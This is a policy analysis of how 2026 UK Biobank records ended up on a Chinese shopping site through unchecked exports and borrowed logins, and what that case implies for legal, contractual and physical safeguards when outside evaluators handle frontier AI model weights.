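In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all researchers, and in 2024 it made the platform the normal way to use the data. By the end of August 2024 it had marked all the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked these exports. A user could open a protected file, alter it, save it under a new name and export it as if it were an analysis, with only a written policy and training to deter them. The committee believes the people behind the listings did this.

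The platform's lack of output checks was known before the listings came to light. In March 2026, a month earlier, the campaign group medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until such checks existed. It was seeking a supplier for an automated system and estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, an expense it avoided by trusting researchers to export only results.

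### The tip-off and the three listings

On 14 April an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing. Staff searched Xianyu and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download free, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Staff compared samples and screenshots from the listings with internal records to work out which projects had received the data.

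| Listing | Where UK Biobank traced it | Explanation from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | An unregistered postgraduate used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale |
| Second | Screenshot: a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Chao-Yang's lead researcher said the dataset was not the one its project had received. The screenshot remains unexplained |
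| Third | A project at Tongji Hospital | An unregistered temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account, exported data and listed them |

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told the House of Commons about the listings on 23 April and called the export "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the hospitals' later explanations are true, his description was misleading for at least two of the listings, because the institution had approval but the person who downloaded the data did not.

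UK Biobank could not verify those explanations. They warrant caution because blaming a student or a temporary worker protects a hospital's permanent staff. It is also unclear whether the registered researchers lent their logins or had them taken.

The charity already paid a contractor to watch the internet for exposed data, but this monitoring had missed all the listings. The risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the email. The charity believes nobody bought the records, but the third seller could evidently supply them, because the contractor obtained an extract.

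### Bans and a criminal enquiry

UK Biobank banned the individuals it held responsible and four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji. Murray had said that three institutions were permanently banned, but according to the June report, the charity may reconsider the bans on Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when its investigation ends. UK Biobank required the lead researcher at Second Xiangya to delete all the project's data and has begun to close the remaining projects there and at Tongji.

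In the House of Lords, the former health minister Lord Markham asked whether bans were enough and whether legal or financial sanctions were available, as Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records. On 29 April, criminal investigators at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, contacted UK Biobank about a possible offence by a third party under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. British authorities would struggle to collect a fine from a postgraduate in China, even after a conviction.

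The bans were also poorly suited to the people who reportedly exported the data, since an unregistered temporary employee had no access to lose. Registered colleagues and their hospitals risked a great deal, so they had good reason to guard their logins, yet in at least two hospitals someone else apparently obtained one.

UK Biobank's response also disrupted the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong. It closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, stopping analyses that were still running, and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some replied that they would miss deadlines for theses and funded projects.

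### Closing and reopening the platform

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, first told participants that the charity would cap the size of exported files and monitor exports daily. The charity expected to reopen the platform in early May. A cap makes it harder to remove the whole resource, but it is a crude way to separate results from records. As plain text, a table with ten single-character codes for each of 500,000 people takes up about 10 megabytes, and a user could export a larger table in pieces over time. Under the stricter condition in the June report, the platform would stay closed until staff or software checked what left it.

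On 2 July the government issued its own guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It tells government-funded holders of genomic data how the government expects them to decide who gets access, what cyber and personnel security should apply, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance favours secure data environments, controls on international access and protective measures based on the Five Safes. The guidance concerns genomic data, but the listings UK Biobank investigated involved tables of health records and other measurements, and UK Biobank had never allowed researchers to download whole genome sequences.

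Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a staged reopening from September on these terms:

- At first, researchers can work on the platform but cannot download any results.
- A manual checking system with limited capacity follows later in 2026, and an automated one in early 2027.
- Only researchers and institutions that have completed their training, annual reports and data deletion get back in.
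- Anyone who posts participants' data in a public code repository faces sanctions.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added that outside experts had to confirm the platform was secure and that the bodies supplying health records had to be satisfied with it. The platform did not reopen in September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, Collins said on 22 October that an independent security firm had approved the platform but that the government and the health-data bodies had not yet agreed. Preparations for the reopening were under way by December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on the 16th about what they could export from the new platform.

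Most of these changes tighten containment. The main exception is the compliance rule, which matters most for copies that no platform can now protect. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' data. About 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026, and some 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed deleting their copies. UK Biobank still depends on the contract to protect the downloaded copies, although it has the right to audit and now plans to use it.

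### Competing explanations

In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie write that academics learn a lot about ethics and consent but much less about how to manage data safely, and that they work in a culture that rewards them for sharing data and code. They blame these conditions rather than a few bad researchers. Their argument explains the listings less well than it explains another of UK Biobank's problems, because people can publish files by accident but offer them for sale deliberately. Researchers had been posting participants' records online along with their code, unintentionally according to a message that Collins (2026) sent to participants in March. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that an academic at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted 198 known exposures since the previous summer.

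UK Biobank already required training. Better training might have made the registered researchers more careful with their accounts, but the people who reportedly used those accounts were not registered, so they had probably never taken the training.

Green and Ritchie are more persuasive about the system. They say that a secure service should work like a reference library, where people read the books but don't take them home, and that good governance does not rest mainly on trust in individuals. Ritchie's work supplies much of the case for trusting researchers, but he made that case about services such as SecureLab, which keep the data on a central server.

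Lord Markham likewise called the incident "a design issue as much as a behavioural one", and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described a structural weakness "built on trust". The way the data was exported supports their view, since a check on outgoing files would probably have stopped a table covering 500,000 people, whatever the sellers' training or character.

A commentary in *Nature*, excerpted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), argues that vetting institutions and researchers "is not enough". It favours remote analysis in secure environments but warns that authorised users can still misuse data there. It therefore calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. Real-time auditing would have been an improvement, since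 UK Biobank's platform provider looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened. Legal accountability is harder to achieve, because governments would have to punish their own researchers on behalf of a foreign charity. China's help in removing the listings is only a modest sign of willingness, since taking down an advertisement requires very little of a government.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should continue for as long as anyone holds the data, instead of ending when a committee approves the project. UK Biobank's annual reports already did this formally, but the institutions wrote those reports themselves. A hospital that doesn't know a student is using a colleague's login will report that everything is in order. Continuing oversight adds protection only if someone outside the institution checks its reports, for instance by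 comparing login records with the list of registered users.

### Individuals, institutions or a state

The limited evidence suggests that individuals made the listings. In two of the three cases, the hospital named one person who had exported the data and offered them for sale. Nothing published so far suggests that a hospital organised a sale, though the hospitals were responsible under their contracts for who used the data. The second listing's screenshot and dataset came from different projects, which is still unexplained. The seller may have had material from more than one source.

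David Kernohan, writing on the higher-education site Wonkhe, calls the affair academic malpractice rather than espionage. He finds it hard to see why anyone would buy the data, because full access cost £9,000 for the first year, UK Biobank waived the fee for institutions in some poorer countries, and nobody could publish openly from a stolen copy. He wrote before the June report and assumed that accredited researchers had made the exports. His point about price is still useful, but it does not rule out a market. Xianyu had about 100 sellers, many of them offering help with analysis, which suggests that some people would pay to avoid applying for access or doing the analysis themselves.

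The shadow minister Lincoln Jopp asked Murray how likely it was that the Chinese state now held the full dataset. Murray gave no estimate and pointed to Chinese help with removing the listings. A state is an unlikely seller, because a public advertisement on a shopping site would be a strange way for an intelligence service to handle stolen records, and a government could have sought the same data through any of the many Chinese researchers with approved access. But that is weak evidence against a state having a copy, since a service that took one quietly would have had no reason to list it. The committee says it does not know who the sellers were or what motivated them.

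### Borrowed logins and unchecked exports

The UK Biobank case is a weak test of whether accreditation and legal penalties can replace physical supervision, because the penalties were mostly contractual, the users were beyond the practical reach of British courts, and the platform let them export whatever they liked. A researcher who has sworn an oath, would face prison at home for misusing data, and works on a platform where outputs are checked might behave quite differently, and the Xianyu listings are not evidence against this.

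If the hospitals are right, the people who took the data bypassed vetting by using someone else's account. Stricter vetting of the registered researchers would have helped only if it had identified those who were careless with passwords. Output checks would have limited an intruder to what they could read or photograph. A staffed safe room would probably have kept them out altogether, since an administrator or a badge reader checks who enters.

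The case also makes clean records elsewhere less reassuring. According to the hospitals, neither of the people who exported the data in the first and third listings was accredited, so those listings would not count against the clean record that Ritchie and Welpton reported for accredited researchers.

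## What would bind an outside researcher who works with model weights

An AI developer that let outsiders handle a model's weights would depend heavily on contracts, and UK Biobank's contracts did not keep its records off a shopping site. Statistics laws protect information about identifiable people and firms, so their penalties would not apply to weights as such. Trade-secret, espionage and export laws might apply, and they carry much longer sentences. But they are mostly aimed at people who steal for profit or for a foreign government, and largely do not cover careless researchers. Few outside researchers could currently break these laws, because approval programmes generally let people query a model without handling its weights.

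### How weights differ from microdata

Weights differ from microdata on several points that the substitution argument depends on.

| | Confidential microdata | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one complete copy | Lasting harm to everyone in the file | The thief can run and alter the whole model |
| Who suffers | The people and firms in the records | The developer, and anyone harmed by misuse |
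| What researchers take away | Mostly tables, which staff can check | Reports and scores, but also large arrays of numbers |
| How long secrecy matters | Often decades | Perhaps a year for the developer's lead |
| How many people need access | Thousands | Probably dozens or hundreds |

The first row weakens the argument most. The argument failed in the earlier worked example once a theft did far more harm than a mistake.

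People whose records are in a health database have no say in which researchers see those records, so the agency has to protect them. A developer owns its weights and can publish them if it likes. It has a strong reason to guard them because it bears the commercial loss from a theft. But it doesn't bear all the harm if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, so it may still spend too little on protection. The developer is also the subject of the research, which a statistical agency usually is not. An agency loses nothing when an economist finds that wages fell, but a developer has a stake in whether an evaluator reports that its main product is unsafe.

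Staff can check a table of average wages for cells that identify someone, and they can read an evaluator's report just as easily. But research on a model's internals also produces activations and gradients, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they reveal part of the model. Even the answers to ordinary queries can reveal part of it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20.

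Limits on export volume, however, protect weights better than they protect records. A researcher who could export 10 megabytes a day, enough for a table covering everyone in UK Biobank, would need about 274 years to remove a terabyte of weights. Compressing the weights would shorten this, but not by enough to matter to a visiting researcher.

Weights also lose value faster than personal records do. The US National Archives waits 72 years before it opens census records, and a diagnosis can embarrass someone for life. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to match Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, within six to twelve months. A lifelong duty of confidentiality would therefore outlast most of the weights' commercial value. A developer could let accredited researchers work more freely with a model once open models had caught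 up with it. That wouldn't help with safety checks before release, because the weights are most worth stealing then.

The practical case for remote access, which rests on cost and travel, is weaker when few people are involved. Giving thousands of accredited economists a supervised desk each would be expensive, so there is good reason to let them work from home. But if 50 evaluators each needed 20 days a year with a model's weights, five desks would be enough.

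### What a contract can do

A contract can forbid conduct that no criminal law covers. One example of what a developer can require is OpenAI's terms for organisations in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to the company's most capable models. The customer may use the models only for approved defensive work, is responsible for everything done with its login credentials, and must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If a breach leads to third-party claims, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

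Those terms govern queries, but a contract for work with weights could use the same mechanisms. It could also ban copying, specify the room and machine the researcher must use, and hold her employer responsible for her conduct. A clause against sharing passwords would cover carelessness, which criminal law mostly does not punish.

Damages are a poor deterrent when the loss is far more than an individual could repay. A researcher who repaid $100,000 a year would need 780 years to cover the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. An evaluator's employer or insurer could pay more, which gives the employer a reason to supervise its staff. A court can also order someone to delete a copy or stop using it, but the developer has to know who has the copy and can't verify that no others exist. A stranger who downloads leaked weights has no agreement with the developer, although trade-secret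 law may let the developer sue him if he knew where the weights came from.

### Trade-secret and espionage offences

U.S. law (18 U.S.C. § 1839) treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The weights of a closed model easily fit this definition. Two American and two British offences could apply to a researcher who takes them. Breaking export law, covered next, is a further offence.

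| Offence | What the researcher does | What she must intend or know | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | Takes, copies, sends or receives a trade secret without authority | That it will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | $5 million* |
| Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | The same, for a secret related to a product or service in commerce | Intends someone other than the owner to gain economically, and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed | 10 years | $250,000* |
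| National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Obtains, copies, keeps or discloses protected information, with a link to a foreign power | Knows or ought to know that her purpose is prejudicial to the UK | Life | Unlimited |
| National Security Act 2023, section 2 | The same acts with a trade secret, with a link to a foreign power | Knows or ought to know that she has no authority | 14 years | Unlimited |
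| Export violation, 50 U.S.C. 4819 | Exports controlled technology without the licence it needs | Wilful | 20 years | $1 million* |

*Or twice the gain or loss, if that is greater.

Copying alone can be enough to commit either of the two American trade-secret offences, and the statute mentions photographing and downloading. Unlike someone who photographs census records and shows them to nobody, a researcher who copied weights to sell them would have committed an offence under section 1832 even before finding a buyer. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum prison terms.

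The required intentions leave some gaps. A researcher who keeps a copy out of curiosity, or to finish her experiments at home, may not intend anyone to profit. One who publishes the weights because she believes all models should be open could also be hard to prosecute, since the prosecutor would have to show that she meant someone to gain economically. Carelessly lending a password would not satisfy either section. Prosecutors could not easily fill these gaps with the main federal computer crime law, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to open a file does not break that law merely by opening it for an improper purpose.

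Another problem for the substitution argument is that the criminal penalty depends partly on the controls it is supposed to replace, because trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect the secret. A developer that removed its supervision because the law would punish thieves might therefore weaken its claim that the weights were a trade secret. Moving an evaluator to a remote screen would probably not forfeit protection, though, since the standard is reasonable care, not perfect security, and companies routinely share secrets under confidentiality agreements.

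British law handles two of these points differently. Section 2 of the National Security Act protects information that one would expect its owner to guard, whether or not the owner does. A British prosecutor also does not always have to prove that the researcher knew whom she was helping, since it is enough that she acted for a foreign power and ought to have realised it from what she knew. Suppose that a consultancy with ample signs of being a front for a foreign ministry offers an evaluator a large fee for a copy of the weights. If she ignored those signs and sold the copy, she could be guilty in Britain, whereas under section 1831 she would be guilty only if she intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

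Section 1 carries the longest sentence, but it covers only information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK. Ordinary commercial secrecy alone would not meet that test, though a model that a government institute was evaluating for its ability to help with cyberattacks might.

Both British sections apply only if a foreign power is involved, so neither would cover an evaluator in London who sold weights to a British competitor. English courts also do not treat confidential information as property that someone can steal. A prosecutor might charge her with fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison, or with an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

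The American trade-secret laws reach further abroad than the statistical offences. They apply to acts outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if anyone committed part of the offence inside the country. They also give an evaluator immunity from liability for revealing a trade secret when she reports a suspected breach of the law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. That immunity may not help her if the model is dangerous but its developer has broken no law.

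### Export control and the rule on weights

Export law can restrict the transfer of model weights even when no one has stolen them. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. In many cases, the rule would have required a licence to send these weights abroad.

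The control never had much effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule, and it formally removed the entry for weights from the control list on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and some other countries. General restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and military uses can still apply to someone who sends weights abroad.

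Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher can also "export" controlled technology without leaving the United States, because releasing it to a foreign national there counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt that answering a prompt releases any technology, since a chatbot user never sees the weights, but it calls access to the weights themselves "probably a technology release". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, likewise calls weights the cleanest fit for export control and notes that such a control would cover a developer's own foreign staff.

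It is less clear how the rule would treat a foreign evaluator who studies activations on the developer's servers. She sees more than a customer but less than an employee who has the weights file. BIS stated in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily amount to a release. That would help an evaluator who glimpsed a few numbers, but it would be less help to one who collected gradients for a month.

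On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used these powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are versions of one model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

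A rule of this kind does not measure trustworthiness. It would exclude a French evaluator who had passed every background check but allow an American whom nobody had investigated. It may still reduce the risk of some thefts, but it would also exclude many of the researchers best able to find a model's flaws.

### Bills before legislators

Recent American proposals mostly concern developers, or foreign companies that copy a model by querying it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on the same practice. The Remote Access Security Act,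 which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

Other measures place duties on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee). Developers subject to that law would have another reason to be cautious about giving outside researchers access to their weights.

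The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest of these proposals to outside access. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over a model's weights on request. Government testers would then have access to weights, which private evaluators have mostly lacked.

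Requiring a licence for weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. The constitutional objection is stronger against a licence to publish weights than against a licence to study them on site.

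### How outsiders get access now

Government institutes have some of the closest relationships with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major models before and after release. OpenAI later gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises government partners computing power, technical staff to work beside the testers, and early access to some models and their safeguards, but it does not promise them the weights.

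President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under terms covering confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. The order does not specify whether "access" means querying the model or receiving a copy of it. It also rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models.

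Private users get restricted models through identity-checked programmes such as OpenAI's, now called Daybreak. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check. OpenAI also requires them to log in with a physical security key holding a credential that nobody can copy to another device. This addresses one weakness in the UK Biobank case, because a student would need the key as well as a colleague's password, though the colleague could still lend him the key.

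Approved users query the models through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding tool and never handle the weights. Approval gives them a model that refuses fewer requests about hacking. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, an organisation needs separate approval and must connect from listed internet addresses.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, all of which first had to meet its security requirements. Vetted organisations now apply for the latest version through verification programmes for cyber security and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price per million tokens, which is how developers charge for queries. By default,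 Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring.

These programmes let trust replace a control. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and an organisation that passes the checks gets the version with fewer safeguards. But the control Anthropic relaxes is a filter on answers. If a customer turns out to be dishonest, the company can limit the damage by reading the logs and closing the account. It could do neither if the customer had a copy of the weights on their own computer, so the programmes are weak evidence that trust could replace supervision in that case.

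Just Security points out that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, for instance by querying the model for help with missile guidance software.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint experts to do so on its behalf. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but its wording may be broad enough to include them. The experts must be independent of AI developers and keep what they learn confidential. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

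The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds a role for external evaluators whom the developers select. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models for testing after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. That access, too, can be through queries.

| Arrangement | Who approves the outsider | Main checks or conditions | Weights or queries |
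|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreements | Developer and government | Terms agreed between them | Queries, as far as the developers have disclosed |
| US voluntary framework | Developer and government | Insider-risk and nondisclosure terms | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, purpose and account security | Queries |
| Anthropic's Mythos programmes | Anthropic, with US approval in June 2026 | Vetting of the organisation | Queries |
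| EU AI Act evaluations | European Commission | Expertise and independence | Queries and source code, possibly weights |

### Proposals for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to examine and retrain a model as well as query it, with technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Their technical option keeps the weights on the developer's servers, while their physical option brings auditors to a secure site. They present legal duties as one layer of protection and compare them with those that bind financial auditors.

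Charnock and colleagues would also give evaluators internal test results and details of a model's safeguards, which can reveal a developer's blind spots without exposing its weights. An evaluator can run tests in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where neither side sees the other's secrets, but they note that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows two ideas from the handling of commercial secrets. A clean room is a physically or digitally isolated place for analysing sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Clean teams address the problem that an evaluator may also advise a rival developer, which accreditation for microdata rarely has to consider. Keeping her out of the rival's product decisions makes her less tempted to pass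 on what she knows, but does little to stop her from selling it outright.

None of these proposals relies on accreditation alone. A scheme that did could combine Britain's course and test with the US Census Bureau's background investigation, then let approved people study weights wherever they liked. Its designers would have to address the objection that the vetters may have their own reasons to refuse an application.

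### Who should choose the evaluators

A developer that picks its own evaluators can leave out the ones it expects to be critical. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make this argument about research that uses ordinary queries in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They find that developers' research access programmes are not independent of corporate incentives, and that researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They want developers to promise not to punish good-faith safety research, and suggest that universities or other trusted third parties could decide which researchers qualify.

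It is hard to prove that a developer has excluded someone for her opinions, because a refusal on security grounds looks much the same. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification for Daybreak or explain the checks behind it. When a technical fault affected the verification of some users, the company removed their access and invited them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. There is no sign that it targeted critics, but an applicant rejected for her views would have no way of finding out. A British researcher who loses her accreditation can at least appeal on procedural grounds.

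Developers can fairly reply that they know their own systems, bear much of the loss if an evaluator steals something, and cannot be expected to admit anyone who asks. A critic may also be careless or have ties to a competitor.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers may study data held by large online platforms, rather than leaving that choice to the platforms. Applicants must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Under a similar scheme for weights, a public body would accredit the evaluator, and the developer could insist on a safer setting but could not reject the evaluator in favor of a more sympathetic one. Signatories to the EU's code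 of practice have already promised not to retaliate against external evaluators who follow certain rules.

A public accreditor that answered to ministers could exclude their critics as easily as a company could exclude its own. Under the executive order, developers and the government choose trusted partners together, and in June 2026 the government decided which American organisations could resume using Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes decisions about access moving out of open politics and into national security, where applicants usually learn less about why they were refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism.

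Physical supervision reduces the risk that accreditation will be used to exclude critics. If evaluators work in a supervised room where copying the weights is very difficult, the accreditor can admit people whose loyalties it doesn't entirely trust. If they work from home, the accreditor has to rely more on judgements about their character, finances and foreign ties, which are the judgements a developer or a government could most easily use to keep out a critic.

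## How a state can act through an accredited researcher

Accreditors ask about foreign ties because a government may try to steal a model's weights through someone who already has access to them. Criminal penalties are a weak defence against this because a government can choose people who do not fear prison, pay those who do, or take over a researcher's account without her knowledge. Penalties still make it harder to recruit someone and help investigators uncover others. But the known cases of American espionage include people who passed a security investigation and then spied for decades.

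### What deterrence assumes about the researcher

A threatened punishment deters an act when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Applied to a researcher, this assumes that:

- she chooses whether to commit the act;
- the authorities can identify her afterwards;
- a court can reach her;
- she expects to lose more than she gains.

The table applies these assumptions to five researchers whom a state might use.

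| Researcher | Does she choose the act? | Can the authorities identify her? | Can a court reach her? | Does she expect to lose more than she gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the state | Yes | Often, but perhaps years later | Yes, unless she leaves the country | Depends on the payment |
| Committed to its cause | Yes | Often, but perhaps years later | Yes, unless she leaves the country | Not if the cause matters more to her than her freedom |
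| Coerced through relatives | Only under threat | More easily if she reports the threat | Yes, but probably not the people threatening her | Not if she fears more for her relatives |
| Placed from the start | Yes, before she applied | Less easily, because she arrives with a clean record | Not if the state gets her out in time | Not if the state rewards and protects her |
| Unaware that the state is using her account or device | No | The logs point to her, not the intruder | Yes, but the intruder is probably abroad | She has nothing to weigh |

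### Money and conviction

Criminal penalties deter a researcher most effectively when she wants money, because she will weigh the offer against the risk. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of spending ten years in prison and would want $1 million for each year she expects to serve. Her expected sentence is two years, so the deal has to be worth $2 million to her. If she would forfeit the payment on conviction, she has only an 80% chance of keeping it and needs an offer of $2.5 million. Doubling the sentence raises the offer she needs to $5 million.

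That would make her too expensive for most criminals and many small companies. A government could easily afford $5 million, which is about 6% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager at an American defence contractor, sold his employer's secrets for a similar sum, which the Justice Department put at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. According to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, over three years he stole software that included at least eight components of hacking tools and sold it to a Russian broker. According to its *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property including a house.

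A buyer can also hide who he works for. Herbig's (2017) study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes how Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold information he believed was going to Taiwan, but his contact was sending it to China. A researcher deceived in this way may underestimate both the harm she is doing and the sentence she risks.

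Someone who believes in a foreign government's cause needs little or no payment. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years and took no money. At his sentencing he said they had wanted "to help the Cuban people defend their revolution". A longer maximum sentence would probably not have changed their minds, since they had already accepted the risk for that long. It might have deterred others who shared their politics, but nobody keeps a record of people who decide not to spy.

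The threat of losing access also does little to deter a researcher who applied only to take the weights, because she no longer needs access once she has a copy.

### Threats to relatives

A researcher whose relatives are under threat compares prison with what might happen to those relatives. Raising the maximum sentence from ten years to twenty is unlikely to change what the researcher does. The people making the threat may be officials in their own country, where no British or American court can try them.

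The law gives a coerced researcher a reason to ask for help, because English and American courts accept duress as a defence to most crimes, but generally not if the defendant could safely have gone to the police. If her parents live in the country whose government is threatening them, though, the police where she works cannot protect them. She may see no safe choice, and may not know whether a court would agree.

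The Government of Canada's *Scenario 3*, a fictional case for training research staff, describes a student reading files unrelated to the student's own work. It warns that such a person may be acting for a foreign state under duress. It advises colleagues to remove the person's access and tell the security services, without accusing anyone. This protects the files, but under this advice a coerced researcher who comes forward may lose her project. To encourage people to report threats, a service could promise to protect their jobs and funding while it investigates.

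Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 known American spies in Herbig's study, and all five began spying before 1980. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which freed many relatives whom the Soviet bloc could have threatened, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail over it less effective. But the study covers only American citizens, and a visiting researcher whose family lives under an authoritarian government may be more vulnerable to coercion.

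Vetting can establish that an applicant has relatives in such a country, as thousands of honest scientists do, but it can't establish whether anyone will threaten those relatives.

### Agents who arrive with a clean record

A state can recruit someone before they apply for access. Ana Montes was a graduate student when a friend, Marta Velazquez, recruited her for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. Montes then became the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior Cuba specialist and reported to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest in 2001.

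A student recruit may have nothing in her past for a background investigation to find. She can earn the statistics degree that ONS asks for, pass its test, or live in the United States long enough to satisfy the Census Bureau. Her studies and her job are genuine, so her referees can praise her honestly.

The state may also get the researcher out of the country before the police can arrest her. Velazquez left her government job and moved to Sweden three months after Montes pleaded guilty. The United States indicted her in 2004, but she was still living in Sweden, safe from extradition, when Herbig wrote in 2017.

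Placing a recruit takes years, which makes it a poor way to steal one particular model. By the time she has finished her doctorate, open models may have overtaken the one her government wanted. Placing a recruit makes more sense if she can expect access to each new model, as an evaluator with a permanent post might. For a single theft, a government would probably find it quicker to approach someone who already has access.

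### Accounts and devices that someone else controls

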